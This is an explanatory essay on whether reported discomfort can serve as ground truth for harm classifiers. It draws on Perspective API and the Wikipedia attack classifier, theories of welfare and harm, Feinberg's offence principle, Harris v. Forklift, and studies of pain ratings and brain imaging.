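# Self-reported discomfort as ground truth for harm in training AI systems

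## What does it mean to use reported discomfort as a label for harm?

A harm classifier is a computer model that scores how harmful a piece of text, an image or a conversation is. Newspapers use these models to sort reader comments, and AI companies use them to clean training data and check what their chatbots write. The model learns what counts as harmful from examples that people have labeled. People often label a comment as harmful because it offended them or because they expected it to offend someone else.

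Many reports of discomfort come from annotators, whom a company pays or recruits to label examples. Users add more when they flag a post or give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down. In medicine, patients fill in questionnaires about their pain or distress, and a developer can train a model to predict their ratings from a face, a scan or a doctor's notes. In all these settings, the developer uses reported discomfort to stand in for whether anyone was left worse off, which the developer cannot observe directly.

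As a working definition, a person is harmed when their welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them, is lower than it would otherwise have been. Injury is narrower and means damage to body or mind that someone can establish without relying on the person's own report, such as a fracture that shows on an X-ray. A report of discomfort can be excellent evidence that someone felt bad and still be poor evidence of injury or harm.

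### How a harm classifier is built

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) described every stage of building a classifier to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on the English Wikipedia's discussion pages, far too many for people to read. Two of the three researchers worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and the third at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia.

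The team started by choosing examples. Only about one comment in a hundred in a random sample contained an attack, which gives a model very little to learn from, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. About 17 in a hundred of those contained an attack. The two batches totaled 115,737 comments.

Crowd workers then read each comment and answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Each answer is a label, meaning an answer attached to a training example. For instance, a worker who reads "you suck" and ticks the box for an attack on the recipient has labeled that comment. At least ten workers judged each comment, and they disagreed on most comments, so the team had to merge each comment's answers into one label. Under a majority vote, a comment that seven out of ten workers called an attack is labeled "attack". The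 team also tried using the share of workers who saw an attack as the label, which would be 0.7 for the same comment.

The merged answer served as ground truth, the label that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. For example, if seven out of ten workers ticked "attack" for a comment, its correct label was 0.7, regardless of how the recipient felt when reading it.

During training the model guesses, and a formula called cross-entropy measures how far each guess lies from the label:

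$$H(y,\hat{y}) = -\sum_i y_i \log(\hat{y}_i)$$

Here $y$ is the label, split into the share of "no attack" and "attack" votes, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's guess at that split. Training adjusts the model to make the total smaller. For the comment with seven votes out of ten, a guess of 0.5 gives a total of 0.69, a guess of 0.9 gives 0.76, and a guess of 0.7 gives 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the score towards the share of annotators who would object. The score doesn't measure how much damage the comment does, whether the model learns from shares or from majority votes. As Wulczyn and colleagues explain, a model that learns from shares predicts what fraction of annotators would call the comment an attack, and a model that learns from majority votes predicts how likely it is that most of them would.

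A moderator needs a decision, so somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which a comment counts as an attack. The team chose 0.425, where the number of wrongly flagged comments equals the number of missed attacks. At that threshold, 63% of the flagged comments were attacks by the annotators' standard, and the classifier caught 63% of the attacks. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also flagged more innocent comments.

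Two further terms, reliability and validity, come from measurement theory. Reliability is how far repeated measurements of the same thing agree, so bathroom scales that show the same weight three times in a row are reliable. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, so the same scales would have low validity as a measure of fitness. The Wikipedia annotators reached 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The team had tried several wordings of the question and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. That is a sensible way to raise reliability, but it does little for validity, since people may agree on a question because it is easy to answer.

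The test of the finished classifier had the same limit. Wulczyn and colleagues measured how well it predicted the pooled judgment of ten annotators, and found that it did about as well as the pooled judgment of three others. A perfect score would have meant that the classifier matched the annotators' pooled judgment exactly. The researchers acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators and that the Wikipedia community might see attacks differently, and they left open the question of "who defines the truth".

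### What I felt, what I would do, what others would feel

People use the word "report" both for descriptions of what they felt and for guesses. "That hurt" describes what the speaker felt, and below, "discomfort report" means only a statement or rating of this kind. "I would leave if someone wrote that to me" is a guess about the speaker's own behaviour, and "people would find that upsetting" is a guess about strangers. Both are predicted reports.

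An annotator can give different answers about the same comment when asked whether it hurts them, whether it would make them leave the discussion, and whether it would hurt its target. By the four-hundredth insult of the day, an annotator may feel nothing and have no wish to leave, but still judge correctly that the target would be in tears. The answers can also be wrong for different reasons. People who say a comment hurt them may exaggerate or understate the feeling, but they have access to it. People who predict that they would leave an argument may well stay, and people who predict a stranger's reaction need to know something about that stranger.

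A patient questionnaire usually asks people to report their own discomfort. Annotators of online comments usually predict how other people would react, or judge the text itself, because the comments weren't written to them. A flag or a thumbs-down is harder to interpret than either because it comes without a reason. The user may feel hurt, may think the post breaks a rule, or may have got a wrong answer from the chatbot. People also differ in how strong a reaction must be before they report it (their reporting threshold).

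### Perspective API

The best-documented case of using a predicted reaction as a measure of harm is Perspective API, a free web service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition doesn't mention injury or any actual feeling. A comment that badly upset a reader but kept him in the discussion would not meet its second condition.

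The wording changed over time. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* quotes a version about comments likely to make "you" leave. Later versions have "people" or "someone", which replaces a guess about one's own reaction with a guess about how strangers would react.

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, pieced together how Jigsaw collected the labels. Crowd workers saw each comment without the conversation around it and rated it on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their answers into a single label. The instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

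Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, while the raters' instructions accepted either one. A comment that raters found rude but that would have driven nobody away could therefore enter the training data as toxic. Customers who read the public definition could not tell from the score that raters had used a looser standard.

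The labelling grew well beyond the early Wikipedia data. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million comments from online forums, rated under the same guidelines, of which 8% counted as toxic. They warned that their bias tests assumed reliable labels, which is not always the case. The released data, known as Civil Comments, keep the share of annotators who called each comment toxic, but later users can discard this detail. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) uses a majority vote to turn each share into a yes or a no, so a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic gets the same label as one that all ten did. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) trained a later version of Perspective on 38 million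 human-labelled records from live traffic. Both *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) and *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) found that the labels also depend on who does the rating.

Jigsaw also had inputs other than crowd workers' ratings. The *New York Times* shared 16 million moderated comments with it, including the tags its moderators had used when rejecting comments. Rieder and Skop describe a separate family of models that Jigsaw built from this data, with scores for qualities such as incoherence and spam. Those labels reflect an editor's standards and need not involve anyone's discomfort. Customers could also submit a "correction" when they thought a score was wrong.

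Jigsaw's documentation presented the toxicity score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. By that definition, more readers would object to a comment scored 0.9 than to one scored 0.6, but the higher score does not mean the comment is worse. Rieder and Skop stress that the scores do not measure severity. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Jigsaw adjusted the scores against an artificial collection of comments, half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of annotators would call the comment toxic.

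Despite this, the service spread widely. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports more than 1,000 partners, 18 languages and almost two billion uses a day. By 2023 the service was also being used well outside comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's head of engineering, Lucy Vasserman, names Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that used it to test the output of their language models and to remove harmful material from training data. The definition fits that job badly because a person alone with a chatbot is not in a discussion that other people might leave.

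Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the tool is closing because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen and Jigsaw has turned to other problems. Jigsaw is not directly helping customers move to a replacement.

### A field that depended on one definition

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself. Most of the others used it as a measuring instrument: 61 to grade language models, 50 to study online discourse and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques.

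They first object to the premise that toxic comments make people leave. They cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and work by Saveski and colleagues (2021), who found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees. This evidence undermines the idea that driving people away is a property of the text, the same for every reader. A service that scores isolated sentences has to treat it that way. The evidence doesn't show that nobody leaves, because total time on a site can rise while some of the people under attack quit for good.

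They also describe a loop. Researchers used Perspective scores to label training data, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective. A model that reproduces Perspective's mistakes is then graded as correct. Developers also removed whatever Perspective flagged from the text that language models learn from. In one of Jigsaw's early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, apparently because of the word "gay". AlgorithmWatch found that a sentence in which a Black woman agrees with the previous comment scored 32%, while the same sentence from a French man scored 3%. None of these sentences seems likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure such gaps but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were.

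Silent updates to the scoring tool caused the most concrete damage. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models, and found that about 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, even though the prompts' wording and their potential to hurt people had not changed.

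Hartmann and colleagues take their account of validation from the social sciences. In it, researchers start with a loose concept, state explicitly what they will measure, and then gather evidence that their instrument measures it. Tests of Perspective mostly went straight to the last step and compared its scores with existing labels. Where those labels came from the same rating scheme as the training data, agreement showed only that the model had learned the scheme.

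Their paper is a position paper, and they acknowledge that the argument about the loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search. They also concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much, and that closed competitors may be no better. Their point about dependence does not require Perspective to be the worst tool available. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (May 2026) still used Perspective to score the text its language models produced, months before the service was due to shut down. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will outlast the service, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

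### Four cases

Whether someone reports discomfort and whether someone is harmed are separate facts, and any event has an answer to both.

| | Harmed | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported** | A child grabs a hot pan, screams, and has a burned hand. | A man complains that the dentist's drill hurt; the filling saves his tooth. |
| **Not reported** | A widow enjoys daily calls from a charming stranger who is emptying her savings account. | Two neighbours say good morning on the stairs. |

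The table classifies the dentist's patient correctly only if harm means being worse off overall. Anyone who counts distress as a harm in itself would classify him differently. The widow is a bigger problem for a classifier that learns from complaints, because she would rate the caller positively.

A developer who uses discomfort reports as ground truth treats every reported message as harmful and every unreported message as harmless. Suppose people report discomfort with 80 of every 1,000 messages. Of those 80, 60 left somebody worse off, and so did another 40 that nobody reported. A classifier that reproduced the reports exactly would score perfectly on any test that used those reports as ground truth. But a quarter of the messages it flagged would be harmless, and it would miss 40 of the 100 harmful ones.

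To find those errors, the developer needs an outcome check, which compares the labels or scores with later evidence of injury or changed welfare. The labelling for the Wikipedia classifier and Perspective had no such check. Annotators answered a question about each comment, and the procedure did not include following up with the person the comment was aimed at. Hiring more annotators would have made the labels more reliable by evening out individual quirks, but it would not have corrected these errors. The dentist's patient and the widow would still be misclassified, however many people voted.

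## Is discomfort itself a harm, or only a sign of one?

A patient whose filling saves a tooth is better off overall, but the drilling still hurt. Was that pain a harm that the filling later made up for, or no harm at all? A developer who trains a classifier on complaints needs an answer, because without one nobody can tell which labels are mistakes.

### Measuring a harm and finding a clue to one

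Ben Bradley's "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) separates things that are harmful in themselves from things that are harmful because of what they lead to. His examples, quoted in Zhou's *What it means for an event to harm* (2024), are being in pain, which is bad in itself for the person who feels it, and smoking, which is harmful because it causes things like lung cancer.

A report of discomfort can be evidence of the discomfort itself or of an underlying harm. When a patient says her back hurts, a doctor who wants to relieve the pain treats her words as a measurement of it. If the doctor suspects a slipped disc, the same words are a clue, and they can mislead even when she is completely honest.

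Suppose a reader truthfully reports that a comment hurt her, and the developer labels it harmful. She feels bad for an hour, sleeps well and never thinks of it again. If suffering is bad in itself, the label is correct, though the harm was small and is now over. If harm means only damage to her health, friendships or prospects, the label is wrong even though she told the truth. Developers should worry about lies, exaggeration and unreported pain on either view, but if harm means only damage, honest reports can also produce wrong labels.

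Zhou also distinguishes harm in some respect (*pro tanto* harm) from harm overall. The drill harms the patient in one respect but benefits him overall, so two annotators who disagree about whether it was harmful may be answering different questions.

### Three theories of welfare

How much of a harm is captured by a report of discomfort depends on what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the usual three groups of answers. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that people do well when they get what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

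Three cases show the differences. A stranger insults a man in the street. A nurse gives a woman a painful vaccination that protects her from a serious illness. A wife pretends for forty years to love her husband, who dies happy without finding out.

| | Brief insult | Painful vaccination | Pleasant deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedonism** | Harms him only as much as it hurts, for as long as it hurts. | Benefits her if it prevents more pain than it causes. | Does not harm him if he never feels any worse for it. |
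| **Desire theory** | Harms him if he wants people to respect him, even if he never hears the insult. | Benefits her if she wants to stay healthy more than she wants to avoid the needle. | Harms him, because he wanted her love and did not have it. |
| **Objective list** | Harms him if it damages something on the list. The sting counts if the list includes freedom from pain. | Benefits her if health is on the list. | Harms him if love or knowledge is on the list, however he feels. |

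The vaccination is the easy case because all three groups can agree that she gained overall, so a model that learned from her wince that vaccinations are harmful would be wrong. The exception is a crude desire theory that counts only what a person wants at the moment, which implies that a screaming toddler is worse off for the injection. Most desire theorists avoid this implication by counting desires over a whole life.

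Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel. You would not know that you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as feel that they are doing them. Hedonists can answer that this reaction comes from common-sense habits of thought, which are useful because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one example.

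The difference between these theories has large practical consequences for a developer. A perfect record of what the husband felt would contain everything relevant to his welfare if hedonism is true, but it could leave out the biggest misfortune of his life if either of the other theories is true.

Desire theories became dominant partly because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and compare across people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices. But choices can mislead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to stay a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener, with no idea what either of those lives would be like. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off outside the monastery.

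Objective lists avoid that problem, but critics call them elitist because they seem to imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some philosophers compromise by holding that friendship or knowledge improves a person's life only if that person enjoys or wants it.

Hedonists count distress itself as a harm, desire theorists count it because people nearly always want it to stop, and objective list theorists can include freedom from pain on their lists. An honest report of discomfort is therefore some evidence of harm on almost any view. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that no harm occurred, since only a hedonist can take lifelong contentment as proof that nothing went wrong.

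### Worse off than what?

Even with a settled theory of welfare, a developer has to know what to compare a person's welfare with. The usual answer is the counterfactual comparative account, which *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes as the most widely accepted definition of harm. An event $e$ harms a person if that person would have been better off without it:

$$W(\text{without } e) > W(\text{with } e)$$

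Here $W$ is the person's welfare over the whole life. The working definition of harm is a version of this account.

In Bradley's best-known objection, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's decision harmed him. Most people would say Batman merely failed to benefit him. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that drafted an excellent answer but sent one that was only good would have harmed its user.

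Justin Klocksiem replied that Robin does suffer a harm, but that Batman doesn't *do* him any harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg disagree in *Doing Harm* (2023). They argue that if Batman does something that is a harm to Robin, then he harms Robin, just as someone who gives a kick kicks. Bradley concluded that philosophers should give up the concept of harm. He thought it deserved to "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed burning things released.

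Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, raise a different problem for the comparative account. Robin is in intense pain, and an all-knowing being therefore believes that he is. The being would have lacked this belief only if Robin had not been in pain, in which case Robin would have been better off. The comparative account then implies that the belief harms Robin, although it has no effect on him. A truthful complaint can fit the same pattern, since the patient would have kept quiet only if nothing hurt. Johansson and Risberg propose that an event harms someone when it adversely affects their welfare, which gives the right answer here. But they leave "adversely affects" unanalysed, so their proposal offers less guidance to someone designing a test.

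Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, 2022) wanted a definition of harm that designers of automated systems could use. In one of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within eight seconds, which is too soon to hand control to Bob, the driver. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. Bob's report of pain is accurate, but whether the car harmed him depends on what his outcome is compared with, since he is better off than he would have been in the collision and worse off than after an ordinary drive.

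Beckers and colleagues make the comparison explicit by adding a default level of welfare, $d$. Roughly, an event harms someone when it causes an outcome whose value to that person, $u$, is below $d$. People may disagree about the right default, which the three researchers regard as an advantage. A family and a hospital arguing over whether a missed tumour harmed a patient can then see that they disagree about which standard of care to use as the default. A developer also has to choose a default. For a comment on a news site, a natural one is the same discussion without the comment.

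The debate is still open. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh argues that harm can be either a loss of welfare or the presence of something bad, such as pain, and that the second kind doesn't depend on how the person would otherwise have fared. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper in which Adam Wingårdh argues that the comparative account fails in most ordinary cases, because there is usually no fact about whether the victim would have been better off without the harm. If he is right, an outcome check can't settle what would have happened to one particular reader, but it can still show whether people who received abuse fared worse on average than similar people who did not.

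### Feinberg on offence

Political philosophers have long argued about whether upsetting people is enough to justify a ban. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict someone's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He did not count being offended by another person's opinions or way of life as harm, though he allowed bans on public indecency.

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, thought that Mill had left too little room for offence. He used "harm" to mean a wrongful setback to a person's interests, such as health, property or reputation, and "offence" to cover a wide range of unpleasant states of mind, including disgust, shame, anxiety and humiliation. *A Critique of the Independence of the 'Offense Principle'* (2020) explains that Feinberg held these states are not necessarily harmful in themselves. But he argued that preventing them is always a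 relevant reason for a law, and in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988) he called this the offence principle.

Nearly everything offends somebody, so a relevant reason can't be enough by itself. Feinberg weighs how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is. Seriousness depends on how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts and how widely other people would share it. It also depends on how easily people could have avoided the experience and whether they chose to risk it. He gives little weight to reactions that come from unusual sensitivity. Reasonableness depends on how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, its value to society, whether it could happen somewhere else, and whether it is done out of spite.

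He illustrates this with an imaginary bus ride on which other passengers do one revolting thing after another, and you can't get off without missing an appointment. The same acts would be far less serious in a private club whose members knew what to expect.

A typical toxicity label covers few of Feinberg's factors. The share of annotators who object to a comment roughly measures how widely people share a reaction, but not how strongly they felt it or for how long. Avoidability can't be judged from the text. The same sentence is easy to avoid on an obscure forum and very hard to avoid when it arrives in someone's inbox every morning, but a model given only the sentence has to score both cases the same.

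Some philosophers reject the focus on people's reactions. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a Rutgers University dissertation, defines offensive conduct as treating people without due consideration or respect, and criticises attempts to rank its seriousness by what most people find upsetting. On that definition, a comment could be deeply offensive without upsetting any annotator. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) accepts that offence can restrict someone's freedom, but argues that regulating it may encourage people to take offence more often.

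Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion. By Feinberg's standard, this definition describes offence much better than harm. A site may still have good reason to remove offensive comments.

### People who have stopped complaining

Feinberg was mainly concerned with people who complain without having suffered harm. The reverse problem arises when people get used to a bad situation and stop complaining. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a widely voiced reason for rejecting happiness as a measure of welfare.

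The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey taken in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers but only about one in forty widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Other evidence suggested that women there were more deprived, so Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in southern India who had no reliable clean water but did not consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to question how they lived, they began to demand clean water and electricity. A classifier trained on their complaints would have detected no harm until the programme began, even though their conditions had been just as bad before it.

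Anyone could dismiss a contented person's testimony by saying that the person has merely adapted to bad circumstances. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, accuses Sen of a dangerous form of paternalism for questioning whether people's choices show what is valuable to them. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* makes the narrower argument that when theories respond to adaptation by counting only suitably informed or rational desires, stricter requirements increase the risk that policymakers will override what people actually want.

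Disabled people have particular reason to resist this. They know their own lives better than anyone, yet others may explain away their reports of a good life as coping.

The paternalism objection is stronger against forcing help on people than against checking whether they are malnourished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can believe a person is wrong about their own welfare and still oppose any interference with their choices. A developer can likewise record evidence of harm that nobody complained about without blocking anything. But that evidence can't just be a hunch that the person ought to be unhappy.

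### The two-part test in *Harris v. Forklift*

American courts have had to decide how much a victim's reaction should count, and whether she must also prove an injury. Teresa Harris was a manager at Forklift Systems, an equipment rental company, from 1985 to 1987. Its president, Charles Hardy, insulted her in front of colleagues for being a woman and suggested that they go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise. He asked female employees to take coins out of his front trouser pocket. When Harris complained, he said he had been joking and promised to stop. He started again within weeks, and she quit.

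A federal trial court called Harris's suit "a close case" and ruled against her. It found that Hardy's comments had offended her and would have offended a reasonable woman, but were not severe enough to seriously affect her psychological well-being.

In *Harris v. Forklift Systems, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court's decision. It described its standard as a "middle path" between punishing anything offensive and requiring a psychological injury. Both the victim and a reasonable person must find the environment hostile or abusive, but the victim does not have to show that it damaged her mental health. The Court wrote that the law applies "before the harassing conduct leads to a nervous breakdown", since abuse can hurt people's work, drive them out of a job or hold back their careers well before then.

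The Court gave a separate reason for each test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in the conditions of employment. A remark that merely offends someone does not change those conditions enough to break the law, so the environment must be one that a reasonable person would find abusive. If the victim does not see her workplace as abusive, the conduct has not changed her conditions of employment.

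The reasonable-person test also prevents an employer's liability from depending entirely on each worker's reporting threshold, while the subjective test prevents a worker from winning a case over jokes that never bothered her. But a woman who has been insulted daily for so long that she regards it as a normal part of work may still fail the subjective test.

Juries applying the objective test, like annotators, judge how other people would react. But the Court told juries to look at all the circumstances, including how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with work. Perspective's raters had only the isolated comment to judge.

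Critics have asked who the reasonable person is supposed to be. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court in California adopted the view of a "reasonable woman", because it thought a sex-blind standard would tend to reflect men's views. That change alone would not have won Harris her case, because the trial judge had already considered how a reasonable woman would react. She lost because he also looked for psychological injury.

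Justice Antonin Scalia, who joined the Supreme Court's opinion, doubted that the phrase "reasonable person" made a vague word like "abusive" any clearer. The Court had listed several factors without saying how much of each was necessary, which he thought left juries "virtually unguided". Juries also apply a loose standard in negligence cases, he noted, but only people who have suffered harm can sue for negligence. In a harassment case, the finding of abuse itself establishes that the victim suffered a legal harm. Scalia accepted the test anyway, because he knew of none more faithful to the statute.

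## How well do pain reports track feeling, and how well do they track injury?

The *Harris* ruling separated the question of whether the victim experienced her workplace as abusive from the question of whether it had injured her. Doctors face a similar pair of questions when a patient reports pain. They can often check for injury with a scan or a blood test, so medicine has unusually good evidence about how often the two answers agree.

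### The definition of pain

In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the main professional body for pain researchers, revised its definition of pain for the first time since 1979. It now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. Because resemblance is enough, people can be in pain by this definition when nothing is wrong with their tissues.

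The older definition already allowed for this. Aydede (2019), in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, explains that the definition was meant to end a widespread view in medicine that patients whose pain had no visible cause had made it up. Doctors who held that view were likely to ignore such patients or refuse them treatment. *Don't tell me, show me* (Jordan, Martens and Birnie, 2021) includes an account from one such patient, Isabel Jordan, who in the late 1980s went almost overnight from a high-performance athlete to a teenager in daily pain. Nobody could find a mechanical cause, and the longer she went without a diagnosis, the less help she got.

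IASP added six notes to the new definition. One distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's activity in response to something harmful, such as a flame near the skin. Nerve signals alone can't establish that anyone is in pain. According to another note, a person's report of pain "should be respected".

In *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) describe how their task force arrived at that wording. An earlier draft said that reports should be "accepted as such and respected", and some commenters brought up patients who misrepresent pain for gain. In the final note, the task force kept only the call for respect. A doctor can follow it by taking a patient seriously and treating her, while still wondering whether her pain rating of 9 is accurate. Margo McCaffery went much further in 1968, writing that pain is "whatever the experiencing person says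 it is".

The task force also consulted Peter Singer and two other philosophers, who objected that the 1979 definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is. The distinction is useful to anyone who turns pain reports into training labels. If pain is an experience, a normal scan can't prove that a patient has none. But the definition doesn't guarantee that every rating is accurate, so the ratings still have to be tested.

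### Rating scales

The simplest way to measure pain is to ask the patient for a number from 0 ("no pain") to 10 ("worst pain imaginable"). A visual analogue scale uses a line instead of numbers. The patient marks a point on it, and the score is the distance from the "no pain" end to the mark.

Xu and Huang (2020), in *Objective Pain Assessment*, call self-report scales the "golden standards" of pain measurement, so researchers judge other methods by how well they agree with what patients say. The scales hold this position largely because there is no better alternative. Only the patient feels the pain, and a racing pulse or a grimace may come from fear or effort. Raja and colleagues cite an earlier IASP task force, which concluded that brain imaging can help explain pain but can't replace a verbal report.

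Xu and Huang want a more objective measure, and they list several ways ratings go wrong. Many people with chronic pain exaggerate it. Others play it down because they are ashamed or afraid of looking vulnerable. The answer can also depend on who asks and how. The top of the scale is also a problem, since a man who has passed a kidney stone and a fifteen-year-old who has never broken a bone are unlikely to imagine the same worst pain.

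### The same heat, rated from 0.07 to 10

Two people who rate the same thing differently may feel different amounts of pain, or they may just use the numbers differently. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022) applied controlled heat to 101 healthy adolescents and adults, who rated it on a visual scale from 0 to 10. For part of the experiment, the researchers scanned them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

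Participants rated heat of 48 °C at 3.92 on average, but individual ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10, the top of the scale.

Ratings were much more orderly within each person than across people. When the temperature rose by one degree, from 47 °C to 48 °C, people rated the pain higher and their brain scans showed more activity in areas that respond to painful heat.

But when the team compared activity across the brain, area by area, participants who gave high ratings at 48 °C showed no more activity than those who gave low ones. The team then applied the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern of brain activity that earlier researchers had developed to detect pain. All 101 participants showed the pattern, but its strength had a correlation of 0.002 with their ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A new model trained on the team's own data did little better. A test with painful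 cold on 73 people gave the same result.

For sound, by contrast, participants who rated a 90-decibel tone as more intense also had more activity in the part of the brain that processes hearing. The scanner could evidently detect differences between people for at least one of the senses, so the equipment is less likely to explain why it failed to do so for pain.

Hoeppli and colleagues concluded that pain ratings reflect real differences in what people feel, and that fMRI is a poor objective check on them. On this view, insurers and courts should be very cautious about using fMRI to catch exaggerated claims.

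Their case for trusting the ratings starts with a statistical analysis that sorted participants into groups with low, moderate and high sensitivity to pain. The groups did not differ in anxiety, depression or the tendency to catastrophise about pain, any of which might have skewed the ratings. But they responded differently to small changes in temperature. The least sensitive group needed a larger rise from 43 °C before their ratings clearly went up. The most sensitive group needed a larger drop from 49 °C before they rated the heat as less unpleasant, though their ratings of its intensity showed no such difference.

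This evidence fits real differences in feeling, but it doesn't rule out differences in how people use the scale. Two people could feel the same heat but rate it differently because one saves 10 for being burned alive and the other uses it for the worst that could plausibly happen in a laboratory. An anxiety questionnaire wouldn't reveal that difference. Nor would the test with small temperature changes, because the team used the ratings themselves to judge whether people had noticed a change. Someone who keeps every rating in the bottom third of the scale will need a bigger temperature change before the ratings clearly move. A person already near 10 at 48 °C has little room to rate 49 °C higher, and the most sensitive group's ratings did flatten out at the top.

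Ratings also fell by about 1.5 points between the first session and the scanner session. The team suggests that participants had got used to the heat or that the scanner affected them. A developer who labelled ratings above 5 as painful would have got different labels from the same people on different days.

### What larger brain studies found

*Interindividual differences in pain can be explained by fMRI*, by Gim, Lee and colleagues, directly challenges the earlier failure to find a link between pain ratings and brain activity. It reports weak correlations between the two and argues that brain activity, social background and psychological factors all help to explain why people's ratings differ.

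The most thorough test so far is *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which used six datasets covering 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea. In one analysis, 399 people received laser pulses of the same energy, and their average ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9. This time, people with higher ratings tended to have stronger responses in the brain areas usually associated with pain. A model trained on data from half of these people explained just over 20% of the variation in ratings among the other half. It also predicted ratings of pressure and other kinds of heat, though less well.

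Zhang and colleagues think earlier teams tested too few people. When they trained their model on 70 people or fewer, it did worse than guessing the average rating for everyone. Its performance became stable only with about 150 people, and searching the whole brain area by area required more than 200. By that standard, 101 people were too few to show that no link exists.

On balance, this result supports the ratings. If people differed only in how readily they chose high numbers, we wouldn't expect those who gave higher ratings to show stronger brain responses to the same laser pulse. Some of the variation in ratings therefore probably reflects real differences in feeling. The model still leaves nearly four fifths of the variation unexplained, which could come from differences in feeling that the scanner didn't detect, different habits with the scale, or noise. Adding questionnaires and other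 sensory tests raised the share it explained to about 36%.

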